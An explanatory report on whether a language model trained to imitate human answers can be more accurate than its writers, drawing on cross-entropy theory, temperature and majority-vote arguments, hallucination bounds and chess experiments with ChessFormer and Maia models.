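# Can a model trained to copy human answers be more accurate than the humans it copies?

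## What it means to train a model on human answers

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a piece of text. Developers build one by imitation training, which means running it over a very large body of text, most of it written by people, and adjusting its internal numbers until the continuations that people wrote get high probabilities. The model's writers are the people whose answers it learns to reproduce. They are also called experts, demonstrators or annotators in research papers.

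The claim that a model can be no more accurate than the people it imitates, here called the accuracy cap, holds for only some of the steps in imitation. The cap seems to follow from the fact that a model that reproduces what people write will also reproduce their mistakes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI safety, states a version of it: there is "no reason to believe" that pure imitation would take a model beyond the capability of the people it imitates. *Transcendence*, by Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), starts from the same expectation but reports chess models that exceed the cap. Both positions are defensible because "imitation" can refer to any of several steps.

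### Matching the writers' frequencies

The running example in this report is a question with four possible answers, A to D, of which A is correct. Each writer gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and each of the three wrong answers with probability about 0.133. Of 1,500 writers, about 900 would say A and about 200 would say each of the others.

During training the model meets the question many times, each time with one writer's answer attached, and nothing in the data marks which answers are correct. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, write as

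L = E[−log p̂(x)],

where x is an answer drawn from the data and p̂(x) is the probability the model gave it. In words: look up the probability the model assigned to what the writer actually said, take the negative logarithm, and average over all the writers. Here is the loss for four possible models of the running example, using natural logarithms.

| Model | Probability on A | Probability on each of B, C, D | Loss |
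|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses evenly | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Matches the writers | 0.6 | 0.133 | 1.112 |
| Strongly favours the truth | 0.9 | 0.033 | 1.424 |
| Certain of the truth | 1 | 0 | infinite |

The third model is far more accurate than any writer, but its loss is higher than that of blind guessing, because four writers in ten give one of the wrong answers and the model assigns each of those answers a probability of only 0.033. In general, cross-entropy equals a fixed amount, set by how much the writers' answers vary, plus a penalty that is zero only when the model's probabilities match the frequencies of those answers. When writers differ in ability and each is equally likely to have supplied an answer, the best-fitting distribution is the simple average of their individual distributions, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

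That is the ideal case, with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit anything. Kalai and colleagues note that matching the distribution of real text exactly would take a prohibitive amount of training data. The usual evidence for how close real models come is calibration. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% are correct. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4, before any reinforcement learning, is well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested base models (models that have had only the first, large-scale stage of training) from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and reports that nearly all were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their calibration broke down when they reasoned step by step before answering mathematics questions.

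These results are somewhat indirect evidence about imitation, because they compare the model's probabilities with correct answers rather than with how often people give each answer. On a test of questions like the running example, a perfect copy of the writers would look badly calibrated, since it would put 0.6 on an answer that is always right. The calibration studies therefore support the general claim that low loss brings well-fitted probabilities, but they don't show how closely any model's probabilities match the share of people who hold a given view.

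### From probabilities to an answer

Getting an answer from a set of probabilities requires a rule for choosing one. The most literal rule is faithful sampling, which means drawing an answer at random with exactly the learned probabilities. In the running example, a perfect copy would then say A six times in ten, like its writers.

Most systems let the user or developer change this through a setting called temperature (T). The system raises each probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results to sum to one. At T = 1, the probabilities stay the same. At T = 0.5, each probability is squared before rescaling, and A rises from 0.6 to 0.87. At T = 2, A falls to 0.41. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one. In the limit, the model gives that answer every time, which is called most-likely-answer decoding.

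Software usually gets the same effect by dividing the model's raw scores by T before turning them into probabilities, which is the form in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026). (The theory section of Zhang and colleagues has an unusual variant that applies the formula to the probabilities themselves. At T = 1 it would give A only 0.35 in the running example. Near zero the two versions agree, and the paper's proofs concern low temperatures.)

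No one can test the accuracy cap without specifying a sampling temperature, because two systems with the same learned probabilities can give answers of quite different accuracy when sampled at different temperatures.

A second gap between the learned distribution and what a user reads arises after the first stage of training, when developers normally train the model further to follow instructions. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six models before and after this step. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on average, while expected calibration error, the typical difference between a model's confidence and its rate of being right, rose by 13.1%. Putting the question in the standard chat format added a further 1.1% to accuracy and 2.74% to the calibration error.

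The kind of further training can affect a model's calibration. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a model fine-tuned only on written example answers was better calibrated than one trained with direct preference optimization, which uses people's choices between pairs of responses. Fine-tuning on example answers is still imitation with a cross-entropy loss. A chatbot in ordinary use therefore differs from the faithful copy that the cap describes, and its accuracy alone can't settle whether the cap is true.

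### Truth plus noise

The other half of the argument is a picture of human error. In its simplest form, the truth-plus-noise model, a writer's answer is the correct answer disturbed by error. It helps to split the error into three parts:

answer = truth + error shared by all writers + the writer's own bias + slip of the moment.

Suppose people estimate the population of a town of 500,000. A widely copied but outdated figure lowers everyone's estimate by 40,000. One writer habitually overestimates the populations of towns, which adds 15,000 in this case, and misremembers a digit this time, which subtracts 5,000. The writer's answer is 470,000.

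The psychologist Daniel Kahneman divided error into bias, which is the average of the errors, and noise, which is their variability. He explained this to Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, where he recalled being struck by how much insurance underwriters differed when judging the same thing. If accuracy is measured by mean squared error, the two parts combine as mean squared error = bias² + noise².

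In Kahneman's terms, shared error is the bias of the whole group of writers. A writer's own bias is steady within that person but differs from one person to the next, so across the group it behaves as noise and tends to cancel, just as slips do. Personal bias and slips together make up random error. But if one person wrote all the answers to some type of question, that person's bias is in every one of them, and it affects the model exactly like shared error.

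*Human Supervision as an Information Bottleneck* (Rodriguez Dominguez, 2026) gives a similar formula with a different third term. In this formula, the human signal is the truth plus zero-mean noise, a systematic distortion from people's preferences, and whatever is lost when people compress the truth into words or labels. For example, a rater who may only mark an essay "good" or "bad" cannot pass on a finer judgement. Such losses affect everyone who uses the same scale, so they belong with the shared errors. Rodriguez Dominguez calls the formula heuristic, which seems right for all these decompositions.

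On multiple-choice questions, errors don't literally add. Error is probability moved from the right answer to wrong ones, and shared error makes one wrong answer more popular than the others. The running example has no shared error, by construction. It uses what Zhang and colleagues call a noisy expert, who picks at random among all the options with some fixed probability and otherwise answers correctly. Setting that probability to 8/15 gives the numbers above, because the expert knows the answer 7 times in 15 and guesses it correctly another 2 times in 15, for an accuracy of 0.6.

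The truth-plus-noise model is relevant to two common uses of human text. The first is pretraining, the initial stage, in which a language model learns from a huge collection of web pages, books and other documents. Kalai and colleagues observe that such a collection "inevitably contains errors and half-truths", which the resulting model may replicate. The theory fits pretraining only loosely, because plenty of web text, such as fiction or advertising, was never meant to give a correct answer. People also choose what they write about, while in the formal setting of Zhang and colleagues, a randomly chosen writer answers each question.

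The second use is fine-tuning on answers that developers pay people to write. This is closer to copying human answers, because the writers are responding to set questions and trying to get them right. Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, argues that this is still imitation, with more weight on a particular set of people. Fine-tuning of this kind improves results on most benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), but he suspects that the model may draw less on niche knowledge it learned from experts, because most of the paid writers are not experts. Training on human ratings of a model's responses is not pure imitation, because its target is how people judge answers rather than how they write them.

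### Four ways to beat humans

Cunningham distinguishes four meanings of "more accurate than the humans." To show how they differ, take an invented example in which three writers each answer two numerical questions. The table lists how far off their answers are.

| | Error on question 1 | Error on question 2 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer 1 | 0 | +6 | 18 |
| Writer 2 | +6 | 0 | 18 |
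| Writer 3 | −3 | −3 | 9 |
| Average of the three answers | +1 | +1 | 1 |
| Best answer to each question | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model meets one of Cunningham's standards if its error is no larger than the error that standard specifies. The weak standard is the average of the writers' errors, here (18 + 18 + 9)/3 = 15. The medium standard is the error of the writers' average answer, which is 1. The strong standard is the error of the best single writer, which is 9. The super-strong standard is the error from using the best writer's answer to each question, which is 0.

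The middle two standards have no fixed order of difficulty, although their names suggest one. In the table, the pooled answer is harder to beat than the best writer. If the three writers were instead off by 1, 5 and 6 in the same direction on every question, the pooled answer would be off by 4, for a squared error of 16, while the best writer's squared error would be 1. Pooling helps when errors point in different directions, but it can give a worse answer than a good writer's when the other writers are wrong in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues use the strong standard, with "better than" in place of "at least as good as", and call meeting it transcendence. In the running example every writer is equally good, so the average writer and the best writer set the same standard, 60% correct.

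The super-strong standard is much harder to meet, because it compares the model on each question with whoever did best, chosen after the truth is known. With ten independent writers in the running example, at least one gets the answer right 99.99% of the time. Even if twenty people guessed blindly among four options, at least one would be right 99.7% of the time, so the standard, taken literally, counts lucky guesses. A fairer version would compare the model with what each person reliably believes, but it would still be very demanding. The model would have to match the most knowledgeable person on every subject, and to surpass that person it would have to get right something that nobody in the group knows. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily meet the first three standards by reducing noise and combining expertise. He believes meeting the fourth would require something further, such as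 inferring an answer from several facts when no single writer knows all of them, and he found little clear evidence of models doing this.

Evidence is hard to find partly because many benchmarks take their answer key from human judgement, so they cannot be used to show that a model is better than that judgement. If the key is wrong on 5% of questions, a model that is always right scores 95%, while one that matches the key, mistakes included, scores 100%. Cunningham suggests two ordinary explanations for a model beating the human score on such a test: the model may be more consistent than people, or the human score may have come from amateurs and the key from experts.

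For some tasks, no answer key could be better than human judgment, even in principle. The meaning of a sentence is roughly what competent readers take it to mean, and the correct decision in content moderation is often whatever a majority of paid raters or a senior employee decides. Photographs are different, because whether a dog was in front of the camera doesn't depend on what the labellers thought. Cunningham proposes testing image models on new photographs of known dogs, or on old photographs deliberately blurred, so that the answer key records what was there and people can get it wrong. In chess, the rules decide who has won, which is one reason the game suits the experiments of Zhang and colleagues.

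## Why a faithful copy is no more accurate than its writers

A model that matches its writers perfectly and answers by faithful sampling is exactly as accurate as the average writer. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to prove the accuracy cap in the first proposition of their chess paper.

### The proof

Suppose there are k writers, and let fᵢ(y|x) be the probability that writer i gives answer y to question x. Whenever a question comes up in the training data, one writer, picked at random, answers it. The answers in the data then follow the average of the writers' distributions:

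f̄(y|x) = [f₁(y|x) + … + fₖ(y|x)] / k.

This average has the lowest possible loss, so with unlimited data the model ends up with exactly f̄.

Now let r(x, y) be the score for giving answer y to question x, for example 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Anyone who answers with probabilities f(y|x) has an expected score on that question of

Σ f(y|x) · r(x, y), summed over all possible answers y.

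This sum is linear in the probabilities, because each one appears once, multiplied by a fixed number. It follows that averaging the writers' probabilities and scoring the result gives the same number as scoring each writer and averaging the scores. The same is true of a whole test, since the test score is itself an average over questions. Writing R for the score on the test,

R(copy) = [R(f₁) + … + R(fₖ)] / k ≤ the largest R(fᵢ).

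The inequality at the end holds because an average can't exceed its largest member.

In the running example, every writer is right 60% of the time, so the copy is too. If three writers were instead right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, the copy would still be right 60% of the time, well below the best writer's 90%. It can match the best writer only if all the writers are equally accurate.

The proof covers any score that depends only on the question and a single answer. For example, a faithful copy of the three invented writers in the previous section gives one writer's number at random each time, so its expected squared error is 15, the average of theirs. This is much larger than the error of their pooled answer, because each answer the copy gives comes from one writer instead of combining all three.

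The proof also doesn't depend on what kind of mistakes people make. If all the wrong answers in the running example were B, the copy would still be right 60% of the time. The difference between random and shared error starts to matter when the method of answering changes, for instance if someone samples the copy 15 times and keeps the most common answer. The score then depends on several answers at once, so the linear step in the proof fails.

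In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated writers whose accuracy they could set. They took a knowledge graph, a network of facts linking people, places and other things, and used a language model to replace all the names with fictional ones, so that GPT-2, the small language model they fine-tuned, could not have seen these facts before. Each simulated writer held the correct version of a fact with a fixed probability, and otherwise a corrupted version with, say, the wrong country. The writers produced 10 million short paragraphs for each version of the experiment. When GPT-2 completed the facts at temperature 1, its accuracy stayed close to that of the writers, as the proof predicts. It did much better at low temperature, and the chess models of Zhang and colleagues also beat the best players in their data only at low temperature.

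### What the proof assumes

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is idealised. The table lists its assumptions and some ways a model might be more accurate than its writers when each one fails.

| Assumption | Role in the proof | How a model might do better without it |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited data, and a model that can fit any distribution | The model matches the writers' average exactly | Training may leave out some of the errors in the data |
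| Every writer is equally likely to answer every question | Every writer has the same weight in the average | People who know a subject may write more of the text about it |
| Every test question could have occurred in training | The match holds on the questions in the test | The model may combine facts that no single writer knew |
| Faithful sampling | The expected score is linear in the learned probabilities | Favouring the likeliest answer can remove random errors |

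The proof also assumes that the training data contains only the writers' answers. If a developer also trains the model on an outside signal, such as whether a program passes its tests, the model is no longer trained only to copy the writers, and the proof no longer applies.

Abreu and colleagues sort the ways a model can be more accurate than its writers by which of these assumptions each one drops. What they call skill denoising needs only a change in how the model picks its answer. Skill selection requires writers who differ in what they write about. In skill generalization, the test uses only questions that are not in the training data.

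The assumption about test questions requires only that each question could have come up in the training data, so a test can concentrate on questions that are rare there. But chess breaks even this assumption quickly, because after about move 15 a game has usually reached a position that no player in the data has faced, as Zhang and colleagues note. They argue that the model can still apply what it learned, because similar positions are close together in its internal representations. This is plausible, but a map of the representations doesn't measure how good the model's moves are in new positions.

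When an assumption fails, the copy can score higher or lower than the average writer. For example, a model trained on too little data may fail to learn some of the writers' mistakes and some of what they know.

### Predicting people and answering like them

The best-known objection to the cap is that predicting text can take more skill than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023) gives several examples in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. One is a web page that lists the products of pairs of prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only has to multiply, but a model that predicts the primes from the product has to factorise it, which is far harder when the numbers are large. Another is a page that prints the hash of a text, a short code that is easy to compute from the text but extremely hard to reverse, and then the text. The results section of a scientific paper can be just as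 hard to predict, because the researchers had to run the experiment to find out what would happen.

The objection also applies to human mistakes. A model may need a detailed understanding of how someone thinks to predict which error they will make. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who can reproduce her character's errors on stage without being error-prone herself.

A change to the running example shows that this is compatible with the proof. Suppose each passage in the training data reveals enough about its writer, through a name, earlier posts or habits of argument, to settle which answer that person will give. A model that could work this out would give the writer's actual answer a probability of 1 every time, and its loss would fall from 1.112 to 0. That would require a better understanding of the 1,500 writers than any of them has. But if the model then answered in the voice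 of a writer picked at random, it would still say A only 60% of the time, because only 60% of the writers do. Its extra skill would all go into predicting who would be wrong and how. Low loss can therefore require more ability than any human has, even though faithfully sampled answers are no more accurate than the writers' own.

In the examples with primes and hashes, the writer had information that the prompt leaves out. Tom Shlomi, in a reply to Yudkowsky's essay, pointed out that texts often give an outcome before they describe what led to it. Whoever wrote the hash page had the text first and computed the hash from it, but the page shows the hash first. A perfect predictor would supply the right text every time. It would be no more accurate than the page, which is also right every time, but no person could do this with only the hash.

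The cap therefore compares a model with what its writers wrote, not with what they would have said if they had seen only the prompt. These are the same for an exam question but can differ greatly for a record of events. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a 2026 post in the newsletter AGI Friday, gives the example of doctors who write case notes on a new disease they don't understand. The doctors only have to record that a patient came in with a cough and later had a fever, while a model trained on the notes has to predict the fever.

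Suppose 70% of these patients develop a fever, and the doctors' advance forecasts are right only half the time. A model that matches the notes will predict a fever for 70% of new patients, and it will be right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. It beats the doctors' forecasts even with faithful sampling, because it has copied the behaviour of the disease rather than the doctors' opinions about it. Similarly, a faithful copy of games between chess programs would play like the programs, no matter who put the games online. So a model trained on text typed by people can outdo people. The proof shows only that a faithful copy of people's answers to a question will not answer it better than the best of those people.

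There is good evidence that predicting text and writing it are different skills. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read web text and guessed each next token (a word or part of a word). They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3, a large model of the time, was right 56% of the time on the same data, and even a model with 125 million parameters beat every person. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

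Some of the gap may come from people being unfamiliar with the way models split words into tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, people gave probabilities for pairs of possible next tokens and again did worse than small models. That comparison is weaker because some participants found the scoring confusing and the interface offered only eleven probabilities.

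Shlegeris and colleagues point out that people still write more coherently than GPT-2, even though GPT-2 predicts text better than they do. They argue that this is because a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh every plausible one. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) adds that the models may have predicted better partly because they store more general knowledge than people do, and that good predictors may still be poor at planning. The experiments therefore support Yudkowsky's distinction between writing text and predicting it, but they don't show that the models reason better than people.

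Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, agreed in his reply to Yudkowsky that the prediction task does not limit a model to human ability, but argued that we can infer little from this about what any particular model learns, since all models have limited resources. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. Predicting someone's random slips is like predicting lottery numbers, so a model would do better to use its limited resources elsewhere. The simplest way to predict systematic errors is often to imitate the process that produced them.

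If Kulveit is right, comparing the model to an actress is misleading for some mistakes. An actress who plays a bad mathematician knows the right answer, but a model that predicts a common fallacy by running through the same faulty reasoning may have no better answer to give.

On the day the essay appeared, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, asked whether a model does its most useful thinking internally, to predict what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. He suggested asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, then asking it to predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the step-by-step version gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying useful human reasoning. Christiano expected each version to be better in some respects. Models have absorbed knowledge about news stories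 that people lack, but he thought imitating human reasoning would be more useful for most economically valuable tasks.

How much there is to gain by abandoning faithful sampling depends partly on how the model predicts people's answers. If it does so by copying human reasoning, it is more likely to reproduce the flaws in that reasoning. But it may also use abilities of its own to predict people, and these could exceed theirs. A different way of asking the question or choosing among the model's answers might then bring those abilities out.

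Christiano also doubted that the difficulty of perfect prediction means much while models are far from perfect. He imagined a game of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is enormously hard. A program can win a third of the time without breaking it, so the difficulty of perfect play would be an odd reason to call that program impressive.

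### Errors that the model adds

The cap is only an upper limit, and a model can be much less accurate than its writers, even when the training text contains no errors. The proof of the cap implies that a perfect copy of error-free text would make no errors either. But real models have too little data to become perfect copies, and Kalai and colleagues show that they should therefore be expected to produce falsehoods that no one wrote.

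Their argument relates writing text to a yes-or-no test. Take a mixture of strings, half of them from the error-free text and half of them plausible errors picked at random, and ask of each whether it is valid. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this test. It counts a string as valid if it gives the string a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

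error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here |V| is the number of valid strings, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how much probability the model gives to the strings above the threshold and how often those strings occur in real text.

In the proof, if the model mistakes an error for valid text, it has given the error a probability above the threshold of 1/|E|, so it will sometimes write that error. If it mistakes a valid string for an error, it has given that string too little probability. In a well-calibrated model, the missing probability must be on other strings below the threshold, and most of those are errors. The factor of 2 appears because valid strings and errors each make up half of the test.

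No pattern connects people to their birthdays, for example, so if someone's birthday never appears in the training data, the model has no way to tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. To estimate how often this will happen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next example is not in the sample. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already proved a simpler version of this result, without prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

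The full theorem subtracts some corrections from this share:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where s is the share that appear once, N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. It holds with probability of at least 99%. With s at 20%, 364 wrong dates and a billion examples, the bound comes to about 19% before subtracting δ. With only a million examples it drops to about 8%, because the correction for chance is much larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so for completely arbitrary facts the bound can't be much improved.

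People don't make this kind of error when they write about birthdays, presumably because those who don't know a date seldom write one down. But a model has to respond to whatever a user asks.

Models can also add errors because they are badly suited to a task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials. Few people would get this wrong, but language models receive the word as a few multi-letter chunks rather than separate letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one. Unfamiliar questions are another source of error. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some models may give the wrong answer when asked whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier, because that wording may be rare in the training text.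 They expect error rates to be higher still when the training text contains human errors, as realistic text does.

A model can avoid these errors by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues describe a system that answers a fixed set of questions from a database, uses a calculator for arithmetic, and otherwise replies "I don't know". This system never gives a false answer, but its output poorly matches the distribution of real text, so training on cross-entropy loss alone would not produce it.

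Later training could in principle teach a model to decline more often, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". If a model has a 30% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so developers who aim for high test scores end up with models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". They propose that each test state a confidence threshold t in its instructions and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t were 0.9, a wrong answer would lose 9 points, and a guess with a 30% chance of being right would lose 6 points on average.

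## How taking the most likely answer removes random errors

Lowering the temperature moves a model's answers towards the answer its writers gave most often. In the running example, the writers give A 4.5 times as often as any one wrong answer. A temperature of T raises that ratio to the power 1/T, so the ratio grows quickly as T falls.

| Temperature | How many times likelier A is than B | Accuracy |
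|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 0.75 | 7.4 | 71% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 87% |
| 0.25 | 410 | 99% |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | 100% |

A model that always gives its most likely answer in effect takes a vote among the answers in its training data. If 60% of the writers answer a question correctly and 40% get it wrong, the model gives the correct answer every time.

How often people give an answer can differ from how many people favour it. Suppose the right answer is A. One writer says A 40% of the time and B 60%, while another says A 40% of the time and C 60%. Both are usually wrong, but their average puts 0.4 on A and 0.3 on each of B and C, so the most likely answer is A. Zhang and colleagues illustrate their argument with a similar pair, whose most common mistakes lie on either side of the right answer.

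### When the vote beats the best writer

Proposition 2 of Zhang and colleagues gives the condition under which this achieves transcendence. Taking the most likely answer scores higher than the best writer if and only if the copy beats the best writer at some temperature below 1 and at every lower temperature.

As the temperature T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely answer approaches one (tied answers share it equally), so the copy's expected score approaches the score of most-likely-answer decoding. If that limit is above the best writer's score, the copy's score is also above the best writer's at some temperature and every lower one. Conversely, if the copy outscores the best writer at some temperature and every lower one, most-likely-answer decoding does too, because "every lower one" includes the limit itself.

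For example, the three writers from the previous section are right 90%, 60% and 30% of the time, and a faithful copy of them is right only 60% of the time. If their errors fall evenly on the three wrong answers, lowering the temperature below about 0.46 makes the copy more accurate than the best writer.

Proposition 2 leaves open whether the most common answer is any good. Proposition 3 gives a case where it always is. It concerns the noisy expert introduced earlier, who picks at random among all n options with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly. This expert gives

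- the right answer with probability 1 − ρ + ρ/n
- each wrong answer with probability ρ/n.

If an expert guesses uniformly at random with probability ρ and otherwise answers correctly, the right answer is more likely than each wrong answer by 1 − ρ. So unless the expert always guesses, the most likely answer is always right, and a copy at a low enough temperature is more accurate than the expert. With four options and ρ = 0.99, the expert is right 25.75% of the time and gives each wrong answer 24.75% of the time, yet a perfect copy would be right every time in the limit as the temperature approaches zero.

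This extreme case assumes unlimited data. A model would need tens of thousands of answers to the same question to detect a gap of one percentage point reliably. It also assumes that the expert guesses afresh each time. If the expert makes the same mistake every time, that mistake is the most likely answer, and lowering the temperature makes it more frequent.

The proofs use the variant temperature formula mentioned earlier. The propositions also hold for the ordinary formula, but the gain begins at a different temperature. In the running example, the ordinary formula improves on 60% at any temperature below 1, while the variant does so only below about 0.31. In the chess experiments, temperature 1 gives the model's original distribution, as in the ordinary formula.

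### How many votes it takes

With limited data, the accuracy of the vote depends on the number of voters. The French mathematician Condorcet worked out the arithmetic for juries in 1785. If n people (an odd number) independently answer a two-way question, and each is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

Σ C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k greater than n/2,

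where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right.

| Voters | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

The last column shows that asking more people makes the more common answer more likely to win the vote. If most people are wrong about a question with two possible answers, a larger vote is therefore more likely to be wrong.

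When errors are random, voting works better with more than two options because the wrong votes are split among several answers. In the running example, 11 voters who break ties at random pick A about 95% of the time. With only two options, 11 equally accurate voters would pick the right answer 75% of the time.

For a language model, each answer in the training data is a vote, so a question that appears there 11 times gets only 11 votes. Many questions never appear twice in the same form, but a model can still benefit from voting if it learns from similar questions together. Zhang and colleagues show this with a small simulation. Five artificial writers sorted points in a 100-dimensional space into ten classes, each using a slightly wrong version of the true rule. A randomly chosen writer labelled each of 10,000 points. At low temperature, a simple model trained on these labels was more accurate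 than the best of the five writers, if their rules differed enough. Each writer was consistently wrong in a different way, so the vote removed personal biases as well as slips.

### Why writers who are mostly wrong can still win

An answer wins this kind of vote if it gets more votes than any other answer, even without a majority, so writers who are usually wrong can still produce an accurate model. Abreu and colleagues tested this with the simulated writers and fictional facts described earlier. When each of 100 writers knew only 20% of the facts, GPT-2 completed more than 80% of them correctly by taking the most likely answer, compared with about 20% when sampling at temperature 1.

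This works because the wrong answers were scattered. Abreu and colleagues corrupted the facts separately for each writer, always swapping in a name of the same type. If the fact is someone's country, about 20 of the 100 writers will have it right. The other 80 or so will be spread over all the other countries, so if there are 100 of those, each gets less than one vote on average. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so all 80 would give it and it would be the most common answer.

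The number of writers also matters. Each simulated writer's beliefs are fixed, so a writer who is wrong about a fact makes the same false statement every time it comes up, and a model trained on only that writer could not separate the false statements from the true ones. With ten writers, the chance that at least two know a given fact is only about 62%. If only one knows it, the right answer comes from a single writer, as do most of the wrong answers. Abreu and colleagues accordingly found that the model could be much more accurate than the writers only if there were enough of them.

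The experimenters made the errors independent of each other, so the result applies to scattered mistakes. It can't show how often human mistakes are scattered, and a misconception that many people share can be the most likely answer.

### Chess players as voters

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on real human errors in chess. They trained several transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models), each with 50 million parameters, on about a billion games from 2023 on Lichess, a free online chess server. The models learned to predict the written record of a game one character at a time. The training data contained only the moves and the result of each game, not the board positions, the rules or the players' skill levels.

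Each model, called a ChessFormer, learned only from players rated below 1000, 1300 or 1500. These are Glicko-2 ratings, which estimate a player's strength from their results. To rate the models, Zhang and colleagues had each one play 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500, though elsewhere the paper gives about 1450 for the model capped at 1000. Even 1450 is a large improvement, since a player rated 450 points above an opponent should score about 93% against them. The model capped at 1500 did not surpass its cap.

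To see where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that ChessFormer 1000 had played at temperature 0.001. For each position in which it had moved, they sampled 100 moves from the model at temperature 1. Stockfish then estimated the chance of winning after each move and ranked the available moves.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Plays the best move | Plays one of the best three |
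|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 44.0% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 47.8% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 54.3% |

The lowest temperature produced an average gain of 2.15 percentage points per move, which adds up because the model made about 38 moves per game. Zhang and colleagues report that most of the gain came from relatively large improvements in a few positions, some exceeding 5 points. Their explanation is that weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious mistake at a key moment. If different players make different mistakes there, the better move is still the most popular.

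Some of the gain may come from reducing the models' own errors rather than human ones. The models could produce illegal or unreadable moves, and they lost the game if they failed to give a legal one in five attempts. People on Lichess can't play illegal moves, so the models didn't copy any such failures from them. Lowering the temperature may reduce these failures as well, and the experiment doesn't separate this effect from the removal of human errors.

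The model capped at 1500 did not improve on its players, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because its data was less diverse. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes extra random mistakes, but the same may not be true of players rated 1500 and 2000. To test this, they measured how evenly players spread their choices over the legal moves in the same position. The spread was greatest in the data capped at 1000 and smallest in the data capped at 1500, which fits their explanation.

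This is fairly weak evidence. The spread could be measured only in positions that came up more than 100 times in a sample of a million games. Most positions in the middle of a game occur once, so the measure mainly covers openings, the start of the middlegame and endgames. Players may also disagree about an opening move without anyone making an error, because several moves may be equally good. There are also only three models to compare, and all of them might have trouble getting much beyond 1500 mainly because they are small and work from a list of moves, rather than because of the diversity of the data.

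### A check from the Maia models

An earlier family of chess models gives similar results. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, describes networks that predict the moves of players, one for each of nine rating levels from 1100 to 1900. According to CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind the project, each network learned from 12 million games between players in the same 100-point band. The project's code documentation, CSSLab's *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, says the models always play the same move in a given position, so they use most-likely-answer decoding.

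Anderson and colleagues say that every Maia plays above the level of its training games, because playing against one is like playing against a committee whose members' individual mistakes tend to average out. Public ratings support this for the weakest model, which was trained on 1100-rated players. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives it a rating of 1487 in blitz (fast games), and Lichess lists it at 1510 in the slower rapid format. But Lichess lists the model trained on 1900-rated players at only 1751 in rapid, about 150 points below those players.

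Each of these ratings is a single reading, and a bot's rating depends partly on who chooses to play it. Still, Maia and ChessFormer were both rated well above the weak players they copied, but apparently no higher than the stronger players they copied. This may be because stronger players rely more on calculating several moves ahead, which is hard to copy for a network that picks each move without searching.

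*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), the paper on Maia, also provides evidence on whether weak players are just noisy versions of better ones. It reports that any two of the Maia models choose the same move at least 65% of the time, even though they learned from players of different skill levels. Each model also tends to be best at predicting players one skill band above those it learned from. We would expect both results if choosing the most likely move removed some random mistakes.

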